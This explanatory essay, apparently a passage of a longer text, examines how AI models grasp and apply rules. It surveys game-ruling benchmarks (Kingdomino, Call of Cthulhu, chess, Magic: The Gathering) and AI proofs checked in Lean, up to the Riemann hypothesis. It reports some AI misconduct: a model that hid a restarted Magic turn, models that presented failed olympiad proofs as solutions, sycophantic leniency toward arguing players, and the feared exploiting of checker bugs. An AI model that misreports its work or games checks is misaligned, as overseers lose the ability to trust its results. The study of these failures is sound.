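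Cao and colleagues also found a similar difference in Othello. A version of OthelloGPT trained on championship games sometimes accepted a move after one opening and rejected it after another that led to the same board. The version trained on random games did not. When the researchers replaced even a small fraction of the championship version's moves with other legal ones, most of its games became invalid. Experts avoid most of the strange positions that random play produces, so tracking the board exactly is less useful for predicting their moves. The difference may also be partly due to the amount of training data, about 20 million random games compared with 140,000 championship games.

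In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues turned to physics. They trained a transformer on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' later positions accurately. They then trained it further to predict the forces on the planets. By Newton's law of gravitation, the force between two bodies is

F = Gm₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers searched for the formula that best matched the model's force predictions. It looked nothing like Newton's, and it changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

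The model may still have learned something general about orbits. Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses decades before Newton explained them, and anyone who knows the ellipse can predict where a planet will go without mentioning force. But the result shows that accurate predictions about one question are weak evidence of the ability to answer a related one. Similarly, a chatbot that plays legal moves in ordinary chess games might give bad rulings on a position that no sensible player would reach.

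### Sound and shallow mechanisms side by side

Each of Beckmann and Queloz's three tiers of understanding requires a different kind of internal structure. Conceptual understanding requires features that bring together the many ways one thing can appear. Their main example is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The feature responded to photographs and to descriptions in several languages, and reached its highest levels only for that bridge. When Anthropic's researchers fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge.

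State-of-the-world understanding, the middle tier, requires a model to connect features in ways that represent facts, such as that the bridge is in San Francisco. These facts may change, as they do on OthelloGPT's board. Principled understanding requires a compact mechanism that covers a whole class of cases. The clearest example is the network that added numbers on a circle. Beckmann and Queloz call this understanding "crystallized" because the mechanism stops changing when training ends. Working out an unfamiliar rule while answering a question would require "fluid" understanding, for which they find the evidence weaker.

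The tiers make it easier to say which claims each experiment supports, but they assume that understanding means grasping connections. Someone who thinks understanding requires conscious experience could accept every result about OthelloGPT and still deny that the network understands Othello.

Beckmann and Queloz also argue that a large model usually handles a task with several mechanisms at once, a "motley mix" of general methods, rules of thumb and memorised answers that together determine the output. They cite a 2025 study in which Merullo and colleagues removed the parts of a model that mattered to only a few inputs. The model became much worse at reciting passages word for word and at answering factual questions from memory, but it largely kept its ability to reason logically. The mechanisms can therefore be separated to some extent.

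Beckmann and Queloz think this mixture of mechanisms weakens the case for trusting a model, because even many correct answers don't show whether the model used a general principle or a large set of shortcuts. Even when a model has a sound mechanism, others may outweigh it. They describe experiments on syllogisms in which researchers found a circuit that handled the logical form correctly. The model was still less willing to accept a valid argument concluding that some apples are institutions than an equally valid one concluding that all apples are fruits, because other mechanisms that responded to how plausible the statements sounded had outweighed the correct one.

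## Rulings on games, graded against the official answer

Most people who ask a chatbot for a ruling can't inspect its activations, but they can compare its answers with the correct ones. Games are useful for this because the rules usually settle the answer and examiners can easily produce new positions. A wrong answer is more informative if the examiner can tell which part of the task the chatbot got wrong.

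### Four parts of a ruling

A referee must first perceive the state of the game, such as which pieces stand on which squares, then find the rule that covers the case and apply it. If the answer depends on earlier events or on several moves in a row, the referee must also track what has changed.

A referee ruling on castling might mistake a bishop for a pawn, look up the wrong article, or apply the condition about attacked squares to the rook. The referee might also miss that the king moved on move 12 and returned on move 20, which rules out castling for the rest of the game. The board can look the same whether or not the king has moved, so a photograph can't settle the question.

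An error in any part usually makes the ruling wrong. If a system gets each part right 95 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all four right about 81 per cent of the time (0.95⁴). The remedy depends on which part fails. Describing the board in words helps a chatbot that misreads photographs, and quoting the rule helps one that doesn't know it. Neither helps a chatbot that has the right facts and rule but draws the wrong conclusion.

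### Five board games and their rulebooks

*LLMs as Rules Oracles* (Peper, Gandra and colleagues, 2026) tested all four parts with LudoBench, a set of 638 questions about five modern board games. The games' rulebooks range from four pages for Kingdomino to 44 for Pax Renaissance. The researchers set up positions in a simulator and showed the models images of them. They wrote every question to have exactly one correct answer.

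The questions come in three tiers. The first covers only what is in the picture, such as how many crowns it shows. The second requires the rules, for example to work out a player's score. The third covers the best result a player can achieve over the next move or few moves. The models answered each question with no rulebook, with the rulebook's text, and with images of its pages.

| Type of question | Mean of nine models | Hobbyist players |
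|---|---|---|
| What the picture shows | about 63% | 97% |
| Applying the rules to it | about 36% | 89% |
| Finding the best result | about 8% | 82% |

The comparison slightly favours the people, but not by enough to explain a gap of 53 points on the rules questions. The hobbyists, three students the researchers had trained for the task, always had the full rulebook, while the models' averages include tests without it. However, even the models that the rulebook helped most improved by only about seven points overall. The hobbyists also had some influence on the answer key, because when one of them disagreed with the expert who wrote the question, the researchers settled the answer by discussion.

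Scores also varied widely between games. OpenAI's o3 correctly answered 75 per cent of the rules questions about Kingdomino when it had images of the rulebook. The newest models tested were Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from late 2025, so the scores are about a year out of date. Newer models may do better, particularly at reading images.

One of the errors in Kingdomino shows how a model can read the board correctly and still give the wrong ruling. Players build a kingdom from dominoes, each with two squares of terrain. Squares of the same terrain that touch along an edge form a territory, which scores

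number of squares × number of crowns on them.

In the position, a player has five connected grassland squares with three crowns among them and one swamp square with two crowns. The correct score is 5 × 3 + 1 × 2 = 17. The model answered 11. It counted the crowns correctly but included only the three grassland squares closest to them, which gave 3 × 3 + 1 × 2.

A small mistake about a rule can also change which move looks best. In a simpler example from Peper and colleagues, a player has a lake with one crown and can place a domino that adds a second one-crown lake, touching the first only at a corner. Corners don't count as connections, so the new lake would add one point. If they did count, the two lakes would score 2 × 2 = 4 together, a gain of three points, and this domino would look best. The correct choice is a domino that extends a swamp and adds two points.

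### Finding the rule and then applying it

Peper and colleagues reviewed GPT-4o's answers to 30 rules questions about Pax Renaissance to see where rulings fail. They recorded whether the model had found the relevant rule and whether its final answer was correct.

| Rulebook supplied | Found the rule | Found the rule and answered correctly | Answered correctly in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 30 | 1 | 4 |
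| Text | 22 of 30 | 14 | 16 |
| Images of the pages | 27 of 30 | 15 | 15 |

Giving GPT-4o the text of the rulebook raised its number of correct answers from 4 to 16, so the text is well worth supplying. With images of the pages instead, it found the relevant rule in five more cases but gave one fewer correct answer. Even when it found the rule, it failed to answer correctly in more than a third of cases with text and almost half with images. Without a rulebook, it had not found the relevant rule for three of its four correct answers, so a correct answer doesn't show that the model knew why it was correct.

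In many of the failures, GPT-4o got the rule right but misread the board. One question was how many blue "concessions" (pawn-shaped tokens on the borders between empires) were on the map. GPT-4o correctly explained what a concession is and where to look, but then listed four when there were two. The answer would have looked sound to a user who checked only the explanation.

Models also copied the rulebook's worked examples too closely. When a rulebook page contained a diagram that resembled the position, a model sometimes described the diagram instead of the position. Models made a similar error in the altered-problem tests, where they fell back on the familiar version of a problem.

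RuleArena, a 2024 set of problems about airline baggage fees, American basketball contracts and taxes, had already shown similar weaknesses in older models. The models confused similar rules and sometimes miscalculated after choosing the right one.

Errors in applying rules can also cluster in particular situations. An unrelated study with the same name, *LUDOBENCH* (2026), used the children's game Ludo, in which a piece must reach the final square with an exact roll. The models received the rules and the position in writing. DeepSeek-Chat and Claude 3.5 Haiku chose illegal moves less than 1 per cent of the time, and the small model Qwen-2.5-7B did so about 40 per cent of the time. Qwen-Plus chose illegal moves only 4 per cent of the time overall, but 43 per cent of the time when the roll would take a piece past the final square. Its average is therefore a poor guide to the case that players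 are most likely to argue over.

LudoBench's hardest questions also require a model to keep track of earlier moves. In one Kingdomino question, a model placed a domino, then worked out the next placement as if the first domino weren't there. It reported a maximum score of 26, when 34 was possible. The models wrote about six times as much on these questions as on the picture questions, but Peper and colleagues found that longer answers were not more accurate.

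Taking the most common answer from several models corrects mistakes that differ from one model to the next, but not mistakes that many models share. Nine models answered under three rulebook conditions, so each question received up to 27 answers. The most common answer was correct for about 70 per cent of the picture questions and 50 per cent of the rules questions, compared with means of 63 and 36 per cent for single answers. On the hardest questions, it was correct for no more than 11 per cent in any game.

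### A player who argues with the referee

Real players often argue for the ruling they want. *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such arguments affect a model's rulings. In *Call of Cthulhu*, a horror role-playing game, players describe what their characters do, and a referee called the Keeper decides whether an action needs a dice roll. The rules require a roll when the outcome is uncertain and failure would have serious consequences.

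The researchers removed most of the difficulty of perceiving the state. Each prompt included a short, authoritative description of the situation, which the model had to treat as fact, and the player's statement. Three language models wrote the cases, and experienced players reviewed them. Of the 5,376 cases, 4,608 required a roll and 768 did not. Each situation came with four versions of the player's statement, which differed only in wording:

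| Player's statement | Example | Required rolls waived, mean of 22 models | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | "I try to climb the wall" | 3.6% | 8.3% | 0.9% |
| Plays down the risk | "I quickly hop over the wall and succeed" | 6.8% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Claims expertise | "As an expert, I easily scale the surface" | 9.6% | 19.0% | 0.9% |
| Gives a plausible but irrelevant reason | "Since the bricks have rough edges, I can climb up without difficulty" | 17.1% | 43.1% | 9.4% |

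Almost all the errors were lenient. On average, the models waived 9.3 per cent of the required rolls but demanded a roll in only 0.08 per cent of the cases that needed none. A Keeper who called for a roll every time would be wrong in 768 cases, or 14.3 per cent of the total. Four of the 22 models, including GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, had a higher overall error rate than that.

These figures may overstate how one-sided the leniency is. The cases that needed no roll were routine and free of risk, so a model had little reason to demand one. Borderline cases might have produced more errors in the strict direction. Some of the "irrelevant" reasons are also debatable, since rough bricks do make a wall easier to climb. The model had to rule on the official description, which already made the action risky, but a human Keeper might also have been tempted to waive the roll.

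The failure rates also depend heavily on which model wrote the cases. Models failed on 17 per cent of the cases written by Gemini 3.5 Flash and 2.1 per cent of those written by GPT-5.4. Even with plain statements, they waived 6.7 per cent of the required rolls in Gemini's cases and 0.3 per cent in GPT-5.4's. The evidence that wording matters is stronger, because each situation appeared in all four versions and 17 of the 22 models did worst when the player offered an irrelevant reason.

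Newer models were not always better. The overall error rate of OpenAI's models rose from 14.3 per cent with GPT-5 to 18.2 per cent with GPT-5.4, then fell to 7.2 per cent with GPT-5.5. DeepSeek-V3.2, a model from 2025, had the lowest rate, at 2.5 per cent. The two models the researchers classed as reasoning models did worse than most of the others, but two are too few to support a general conclusion.

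Chen, Shen and colleagues connect the leniency to sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users. Whatever the cause, a user can avoid some of the leniency by describing the situation plainly, without arguing for a particular ruling. In a dispute between two players, a neutral third person could write the question.

### Fouls on video

Refereeing a sport requires perceiving much more than ruling on a board game does. *RefereeBench* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) contains 925 clips from 11 sports, including football, ice hockey and water polo. For each clip, models answered seven multiple-choice questions, such as whether there was a foul, what kind it was, what penalty it deserved and when it happened. About 30 certified referees wrote the questions and answers, and a senior referee settled disagreements.

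The best models, Doubao-Seed-1.8 and Gemini 3 Pro, answered about 60 per cent of the questions correctly, and the best open model, Qwen3-VL, answered 47 per cent. Guessing would score a little over 25 per cent. The models were better at recognising that something had happened, and to whom, than at giving the reason for the decision or finding the moment of the foul. As with the board games, perceiving the state of play was easier than applying the rule to it.

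The models also tended to see fouls in normal play. This is the opposite of the leniency in *Call of Cthulhu*, so chatbots don't always err on the same side. The difference may come from the wording of the prompt, because asking "Is there a foul?" encourages a model to look for one, while saying that a player wants to climb a wall encourages it to say yes.

Sound made a large difference to the models' scores, which makes the results harder to interpret. Xu and colleagues found their clips by searching the commentary for words such as "foul" and "penalty", and kept the audio, so a model may sometimes have repeated a commentator's verdict or reacted to a whistle. The scores may be too optimistic for a fan with a phone at an amateur match, who would have no commentary.

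### Illegal moves in chess

Giving a model the chess position in writing removes nearly all the difficulty of perceiving it, and a short program can check whether a move is legal. In *LLM Chess* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025), 44 models each played 30 games as Black against an opponent that chose legal moves at random. Before each move, the model could request the board or a list of all legal moves. It lost if it gave three invalid replies in a row or took ten turns without moving.

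| | Games lost through invalid replies or failure to move | Games drawn | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 reasoning models | 24.4% | 30.2% | 45.4% |
| 29 other models | 71.9% | 24.6% | 0.7% |

The other models were checkmated in the remaining 2.8 per cent of their games, by an opponent with no plan. Qwen2.5-Max could play by the rules almost indefinitely without getting closer to winning. It never lost a game through invalid replies, but it drew 29 of its 30 games and lost the other.

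It is tempting to conclude that most of the 2024 and early 2025 models didn't know how the pieces move. But a list of legal moves was available on request, so a model could avoid illegal moves by copying one from the list. Many of the losses therefore show a failure to follow the procedure. To separate this from knowledge of the rules, Kolasani and colleagues changed how two reasoning models received the list. The scores count a win as one point and a draw as half, as a percentage of the maximum:

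| List of legal moves | Grok 3 Mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Available on request | 61.7% | 73.3% |
| Always in the prompt | 68.3% | 93.3% |
| Not available | 36.7% | 86.7% |

Grok 3 Mini seems to have relied on the list, because its score fell 25 points without it. o4-mini scored higher both when the list was always there and when it was never there. Its main difficulty was probably the menu of actions, since both changes shortened the menu. With only 30 games per setting, each score has a standard error of up to 9 points, so chance could explain the smaller differences.

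Giving a model a list of the legal moves helps it play a game, but makes the game useless as a test of its rulings, because the list already contains the answers. An examiner who wants to know whether the model can work out which moves are legal should withhold the list.

A move may also be counted as illegal only because it is badly written. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) asked models for moves in standard notation and counted an answer as illegal if the software couldn't read it. The software couldn't read 14.4 per cent of Claude Opus's answers, but only 0.07 per cent of GPT-4o's. *Cards Against Contamination* (Alrashed, Wang and Orabona, 2026) found that models won noticeably more often at a new card game when the software searched the whole answer for a legal move instead of requiring a fixed format. Errors in notation matter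 if another program has to read the answer, but a person at a chessboard would usually understand what the model meant.

### From one move to a whole game

As in the Tower of Hanoi, small error rates add up over a chess game. Suppose 99.5 per cent of a model's moves are legal, it makes 40 moves in a game, and its errors are independent of one another. The probability of a game without an illegal move is

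0.995⁴⁰ ≈ 0.82,

so about 18 games in 100 contain at least one. The result is very sensitive to the rate per move:

| Legal moves | Games of 40 moves without an error |
|---|---|
| 98% | 45% |
| 99% | 67% |
| 99.5% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 96% |

To complete 90 per cent of its games without an error, the model would need a rate of about 99.74 per cent per move.

In practice, errors are unlikely to be independent. They tend to cluster in unusual positions, as they did with Qwen-Plus in Ludo, and a model that misreads the board once may do so again on the next move. Suppose 1,000 games of 40 moves contain 200 illegal moves, the same 0.5 per cent rate. If the errors came in clusters of ten, they would affect only 20 games and leave 98 per cent error-free. If no game had more than one, they would affect 200 games and leave 80 per cent error-free. Independence is therefore close to the worst case, because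 clustering can only raise the share of error-free games.

When errors cluster in difficult positions, someone with one of those positions may face a far higher chance of a wrong ruling than 0.5 per cent, and an average over ordinary games doesn't show this.

A program that rejects illegal moves and asks the model again can remove most of the problem. If each attempt independently had a 0.5 per cent chance of error, three failures in a row would happen about once in eight million moves. A model that has misread the position may repeat its mistake, so the real rate would be higher. This remedy works only where such a program exists, and someone who has one can check legality without the chatbot.

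### Playing well is a different test

Choosing a good move requires more than knowing the rules. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) used a program to generate 100 new positions, so no model could have seen them. Each game began with six random moves by each side, and the chess engine Stockfish then played on at varying strengths. The program kept positions with a single best move that the player had missed, and removed many in which that move was an obvious capture.

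When the test appeared in December 2025, the best model found fewer than 40 per cent of the moves. Five people, most of them strong club players or better, each tried about 20 of the puzzles and scored between 40 and 75 per cent. They usually took a few minutes per puzzle. Their puzzles were somewhat harder than the full set, so the comparison slightly understates how well they did. But a score on 20 puzzles has a standard error of around 10 points, so the differences between players mean little.

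An outside audit in October 2026 found that several versions of Claude often used up their token allowance before submitting a chess move, which had been scored as a wrong answer. Epoch AI then changed the software so that a model that runs out has to answer immediately, and retested every model it could. The new scores were broadly similar to the old ones.

A chess rating gives a better idea of progress over time. In the Elo system, a player with rating R expects to score

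E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R′ − R)/400))

points per game against an opponent with rating R′, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5. Kolasani and colleagues estimated ratings for the stronger models by playing them against a chess engine set to known levels. In 2025, the best of these was o3 at low effort, with 758, slightly above the average player on the website Chess.com. By May 2026, according to Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, GPT-5.5 led the same project's leaderboard with 1532, just ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro with 1511. If the two ratings are on the same scale, the formula predicts that GPT-5.5 would score about 99 points in 100 games against the o3 of a year earlier.

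Results published in the same year can still differ greatly. *ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) ran more than 800 games with 13 models. None of the models could beat Maia-1100, an engine that plays like a human amateur, and some lost to an opponent that moved at random. Papers often appear many months after their experiments, so the models' date matters more than the publication date.

Ratings from different sources are also hard to compare. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) estimates a rating of 2201 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, almost 700 points above its rating on the *LLM Chess Leaderboard*. The 2201 is on the website Lichess's scale for fast games, where the median grandmaster has 2730. The leaderboard comes with a warning that ratings from different groups of players don't measure the same thing. The two projects also gave the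 model its positions and instructions in different ways.

### Queen, a language model attached to a chess network

Bhaskar and colleagues at Princeton University built Queen, a system that plays better than any of the general models they tested. Its estimated rating is 2697, compared with 2201 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2071 for GPT-5.6-Sol. It has about four billion parameters, roughly a thousandth as many as the largest models. It can also explain its moves in ordinary English.

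Queen combines two networks. One is a version of Leela Chess Zero, which plays at close to superhuman level even without searching ahead, but outputs only moves and chances of winning. The other is SmolLM3, a small general language model with little or no special training in chess. Extra connections let the language model use Leela's internal activity as it writes. The rating of 2697 therefore belongs to the combination, and most of the chess knowledge comes from Leela. It isn't evidence that a language model of this size could play like a grandmaster without the chess network.

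The training followed nearly the same steps as a ruling. The researchers first trained the connections with questions about which piece stands on which square. They then asked which moves, captures and checks were possible, and finally both kinds of question about the position after up to eight more moves. A program generated and checked all the answers.

After this training and a first round of imitating GPT-5.6-Sol's explanations, the system still recommended weak and illegal moves, even with access to the expert network Leela. The researchers then had it analyse the positions that would follow its three most promising moves and combine the results into a better explanation, which they used to train it. Over seven rounds, its rating rose from 1782 to 2697. GPT-4o had the same trouble with the Pax Renaissance rulebook, as it often had the relevant information but failed to use it.

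### Card games without a rules engine

Most computer versions of games include a rules engine, a program that prevents illegal moves. MTG Auto Deck's *MTG Bench* (2026) has models play turns of *Magic: The Gathering* without one. In this card game, thousands of cards each add their own rules. Software handles only deck operations, such as drawing and shuffling. The model must track everything else and apply every card's text correctly.

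In June 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest overall score, 95.4, followed by Claude Fable 5 with 90.3. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 39.8 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 12.8. GPT-5.5 also graded every turn, including its own. If it misunderstands a rule, it could make an error as a player and then miss that error as the judge, so its first place is less certain than the large gaps further down.

The best models' mistakes were mostly failures to keep track. GPT-5.5 once set some cards aside, as a card's text required, but didn't return them to the deck, and it reported the mistake itself. Claude Fable 5 made an error with the deck software and tried to restart the turn without mentioning it, which was found later during grading.

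MTG Auto Deck also reports that models were much better at judging whether a finished turn was legal than at playing a legal turn. A judge has the whole turn in writing and can compare each step with the card's text, while a player also has to choose the steps and remember their effects. If this holds for other games, a model would give wrong rulings on other players' moves less often than its own illegal moves suggest, and asking it afterward to check a written record of the game could catch some of its mistakes.

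## Mathematics: final answers, written proofs and machine-checked proofs

A judge can check a finished turn of *Magic* against the cards because the whole turn is in writing. A mathematical proof is also a written record, and mathematicians can make it precise enough for a program to check every step. In 2026, such programs confirmed AI proofs of problems that people had failed to solve for decades. These problems had no answer key or published solution that a model could have memorised.

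### Three ways to mark mathematics

Most tests of models' mathematics compare a final number with an answer key. This makes marking quick and objective, but a wrong method can earn full marks. Suppose we put points on a circle and join every pair with a straight line, placing the points so that no three lines cross at the same spot inside the circle. Two points divide the disc into 2 regions, three into 4, four into 8 and five into 16. A model that assumes the number always doubles will give the right answer for five points, but for six it will answer 32 when there are only 31 regions.

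A written proof has to show why the answer is correct, so an expert would reject the doubling argument even for five points. But experts work slowly and sometimes miss a gap. In a formal proof, the author writes every step in a strict computer language, and a proof checker accepts the proof only if each step follows from the stated rules.

| What the model produces | Who or what checks it | What the check can miss |
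|---|---|---|
| A number | An answer key | Bad reasoning that happens to give the right number |
| A written proof | Expert graders | A gap in the argument |
| A formal proof | A proof checker | A difference between the formal statement and the intended one |

### From the US olympiad to a gold medal

By early 2025, reasoning models did very well on the AIME, an American school competition in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. The next stage, the US Mathematical Olympiad, asks for six full proofs. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) tested reasoning models on that year's Olympiad problems soon after the problems were released, before solutions could reach the training data, and had experts mark the answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with about a quarter of the points, and most of the 11 models got less than 5 per cent.

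The models routinely presented their failed attempts as solutions, whereas students who can't solve an olympiad problem usually know it. The models also dismissed essential steps as obvious and mistook patterns in a few small cases for general rules, as in the circle example. When the researchers used language models to grade the attempts, the scores were up to 20 times too high.

In July 2025, an advanced version of Google DeepMind's Gemini reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It solved five of the six problems in ordinary language and scored 35 points out of 42, the minimum for gold. The olympiad's coordinators marked its proofs. OpenAI had former medallists mark the proofs of an experimental model and reported the same score.

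The two olympiads set different problems, so the rise from about 25 to 83 per cent is only a rough measure of progress. Part of the rise also came from a better procedure. Yichen Huang and Lin Yang got the ordinary Gemini 2.5 Pro to produce proofs of the same five problems by making it repeatedly check and rewrite its drafts.

Automatic grading also improved. The grader in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) differed from the experts by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. That is accurate enough to pick the most promising of several drafts but not to certify a proof, since a single lost point may reflect a gap that makes the proof fail.

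### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, statements and proofs. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, calls it the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians. Much of its appeal comes from Mathlib, a shared library of checked mathematics that anyone can build on. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, reports that it contains nearly 300,000 theorems and 2.5 million lines of code.

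Here is a Lean proof that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```
theorem even_add_even (a b m n : Nat)
    (ha : a = 2 * m) (hb : b = 2 * n) :
    a + b = 2 * (m + n) := by
  rw [ha, hb, Nat.mul_add]
```

The first three lines state that, for natural numbers a, b, m and n, if a is twice m and b is twice n, then a + b is twice m + n. The last line is the proof, in which "rw" is short for "rewrite". Lean replaces a with 2 × m and b with 2 × n, which leaves 2 × m + 2 × n = 2 × (m + n) to prove. Nat.mul_add is Lean's name for the rule for multiplying out brackets. Applying it to the right-hand side makes the two sides identical, and Lean accepts the proof. If the statement had ended in 2 * (m + n + 1), the two sides would still differ after these steps and Lean would report an error.

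The "rw" command is itself a program and could contain a mistake, but it doesn't decide whether the proof is correct. It produces a longer proof in elementary steps, and a small part of Lean called the kernel checks those steps. The kernel applies the same rules regardless of where a proof came from, so mathematicians can accept a checked proof from a model whose other answers they would not trust.

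Formal proofs used to take people a very long time. According to Hales, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took 20 work-years and ran to 500,000 lines. In September 2026, an internal Anthropic model completed a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The model was translating known mathematics. It followed a 1995 account of Andrew Wiles's proof, as the mathematician Kevin Buzzard explains in *FLT* (2026), on his blog Xena.

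### When the kernel has a bug

The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if we repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. From 6, for example, we get 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an invalid Lean disproof of the conjecture, made with AI assistance. It relied on a bug in Lean's kernel, and the kernel accepted it. So did nanoda, a separate checker that another programmer had written in a different language.

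De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, reports that Lean's developers fixed the bug an hour after someone isolated it. A week-old version of nanoda had also accepted the disproof, because of a different bug that nanoda's developers had already fixed. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, is unimpressed by independent checkers and knows of no case in which one caught a false proof that a proof assistant's kernel had accepted. That is fair on the record so far, but by de Moura's account an up-to-date copy of nanoda would have caught this false proof.

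*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), also by de Moura, describes a new checker for Lean proofs called con-leche. Claude wrote the checker and a proof that it can never accept a contradiction, under the close supervision of the programmer Joachim Breitner. The proof assumes that standard set theory is consistent, and the software that turns con-leche into a running program could still have faults. A second version, con-ron, is written in another language to guard against those faults.

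The fear behind this work is that exploiting a bug might be easier for an AI agent than proving a theorem. Breitner (2026) says in *Riemann con leche* that he hasn't yet seen an agent try this without being asked.

### Whether the theorem says what it should

The kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but it cannot check that this statement is the one people had in mind. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), another post by Buzzard, gives the example of a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. This looks right but is false in Lean, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts the statement as well-formed, though it has no valid proof.

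A statement that is accidentally too weak is more dangerous, because the checker will accept a proof of it. If someone typed the condition on n as "at least 3 and less than 3", the theorem would cover no numbers and could be proved in one line.

The classification of finite simple groups shows how hard such mistakes can be to rule out. A group is a collection of operations that we can combine and undo, such as the rotations of a cube. The finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, much as primes are for whole numbers. The classification lists them all, in several infinite families and 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. The human proof fills about 15,000 pages.

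Specialists announced in the early 1980s that the proof of the classification of finite simple groups was complete, but the part on a family called quasithin groups was unfinished. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap only in 2004, so a proof that experts have accepted isn't a perfect standard for judging a machine's proof. In October 2026, the company Axiom Math announced that its AI system had proved the classification in Lean.

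Checking that Axiom's system proved the right statement is harder than checking that its proof is valid. The file with the statement depends on more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated code. About 5,600 of those lines contain definitions that matter, including those of the sporadic groups, and Buzzard has met nobody who claims to have checked them carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that the system managed to prove it.

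This evidence can rule out only one kind of wrong definition. If a definition had left a group off the list, the classification would be false and no proof would pass. But if a definition were so loose that it let extra groups onto the list, the theorem would be weaker than intended and still provable, so someone has to read the definitions to rule that out. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) welcome large-scale formalisation but warn that a careless rush could do lasting damage.

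### The Unique Games Conjecture

In May 2026 OpenAI published a model's disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points in a plane. Ten more results followed in August, described in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026). By 21 September a newer internal model had solved more than 100 long-standing problems, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. The company released 722 papers on 6 October. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

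The best known of these results is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Suppose x, y and z can each be 0, 1 or 2, and we count in a circle so that 2 + 1 is 0. We want

y = x + 1, z = y + 1 and x = z + 2.

"Unique" means that in each equation, the value of one variable determines the value of the other. Going round all three equations adds 4 to x, which on this circle is the same as adding 1, so they can't all hold, but any two can. When all the equations in such a puzzle can hold together, we can easily find a solution by choosing a value for one variable and following the equations from there.

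The conjecture states that, if the variables have enough possible values, it is NP-hard to tell puzzles in which nearly all of the equations can be true at once from puzzles in which hardly any can. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Many results about the limits of approximate solutions depended on the conjecture.

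OpenAI's Lean code for this proof runs to 475 files. According to *What the Machine Invented* (2026), which searches the release for new methods, the code contains the full statement and proves several earlier human theorems from scratch. Aaronson wrote the next day in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that hardly anyone had yet understood any of the proofs in the release. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who is married to Aaronson and had worked on the conjecture for years, told him that the paper was "so horribly written" that she needed AI help to read it.

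About 45 per cent of the papers in the release came with some Lean code. Of 290 theorems with code, Buzzard counts around 38 where the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. The code for a paper on Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, proves only a corollary. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that some of the papers without code "could have issues". OpenAI has withdrawn three of them because of a sign error. That is less than 1 per cent of the roughly 400 papers, but it counts only the mistakes people had found within about five weeks.

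### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which starts from the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and which mathematicians extend to complex numbers s where the sum has no finite value. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis, as Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains, is that all its other zeros lie on one line, where the real part of s is ½. It follows that the number of primes up to x stays very close to a standard estimate. The gap grows no faster than √x times the logarithm of x.

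On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, written in 17 million lines of Lean. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks that is probably more Lean than people have ever written by hand. There is no ordinary paper, though Alpöge attempted one that passed 250,000 pages. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics*, quotes him calling it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

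The next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof. They answered the four questions that Buzzard had recommended asking about any such code:

1. **Is the formal statement right?** It was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had published an account of it more than a year before the proof.
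2. **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people compiled it and got the same result.
3. **Does it prove that statement?** Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's and found them identical.
4. **Is the proof valid?** Lean's kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several other checkers all accepted it.

We have more reason to trust this proof than the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, because people had written and read the statement long before any machine proved it.

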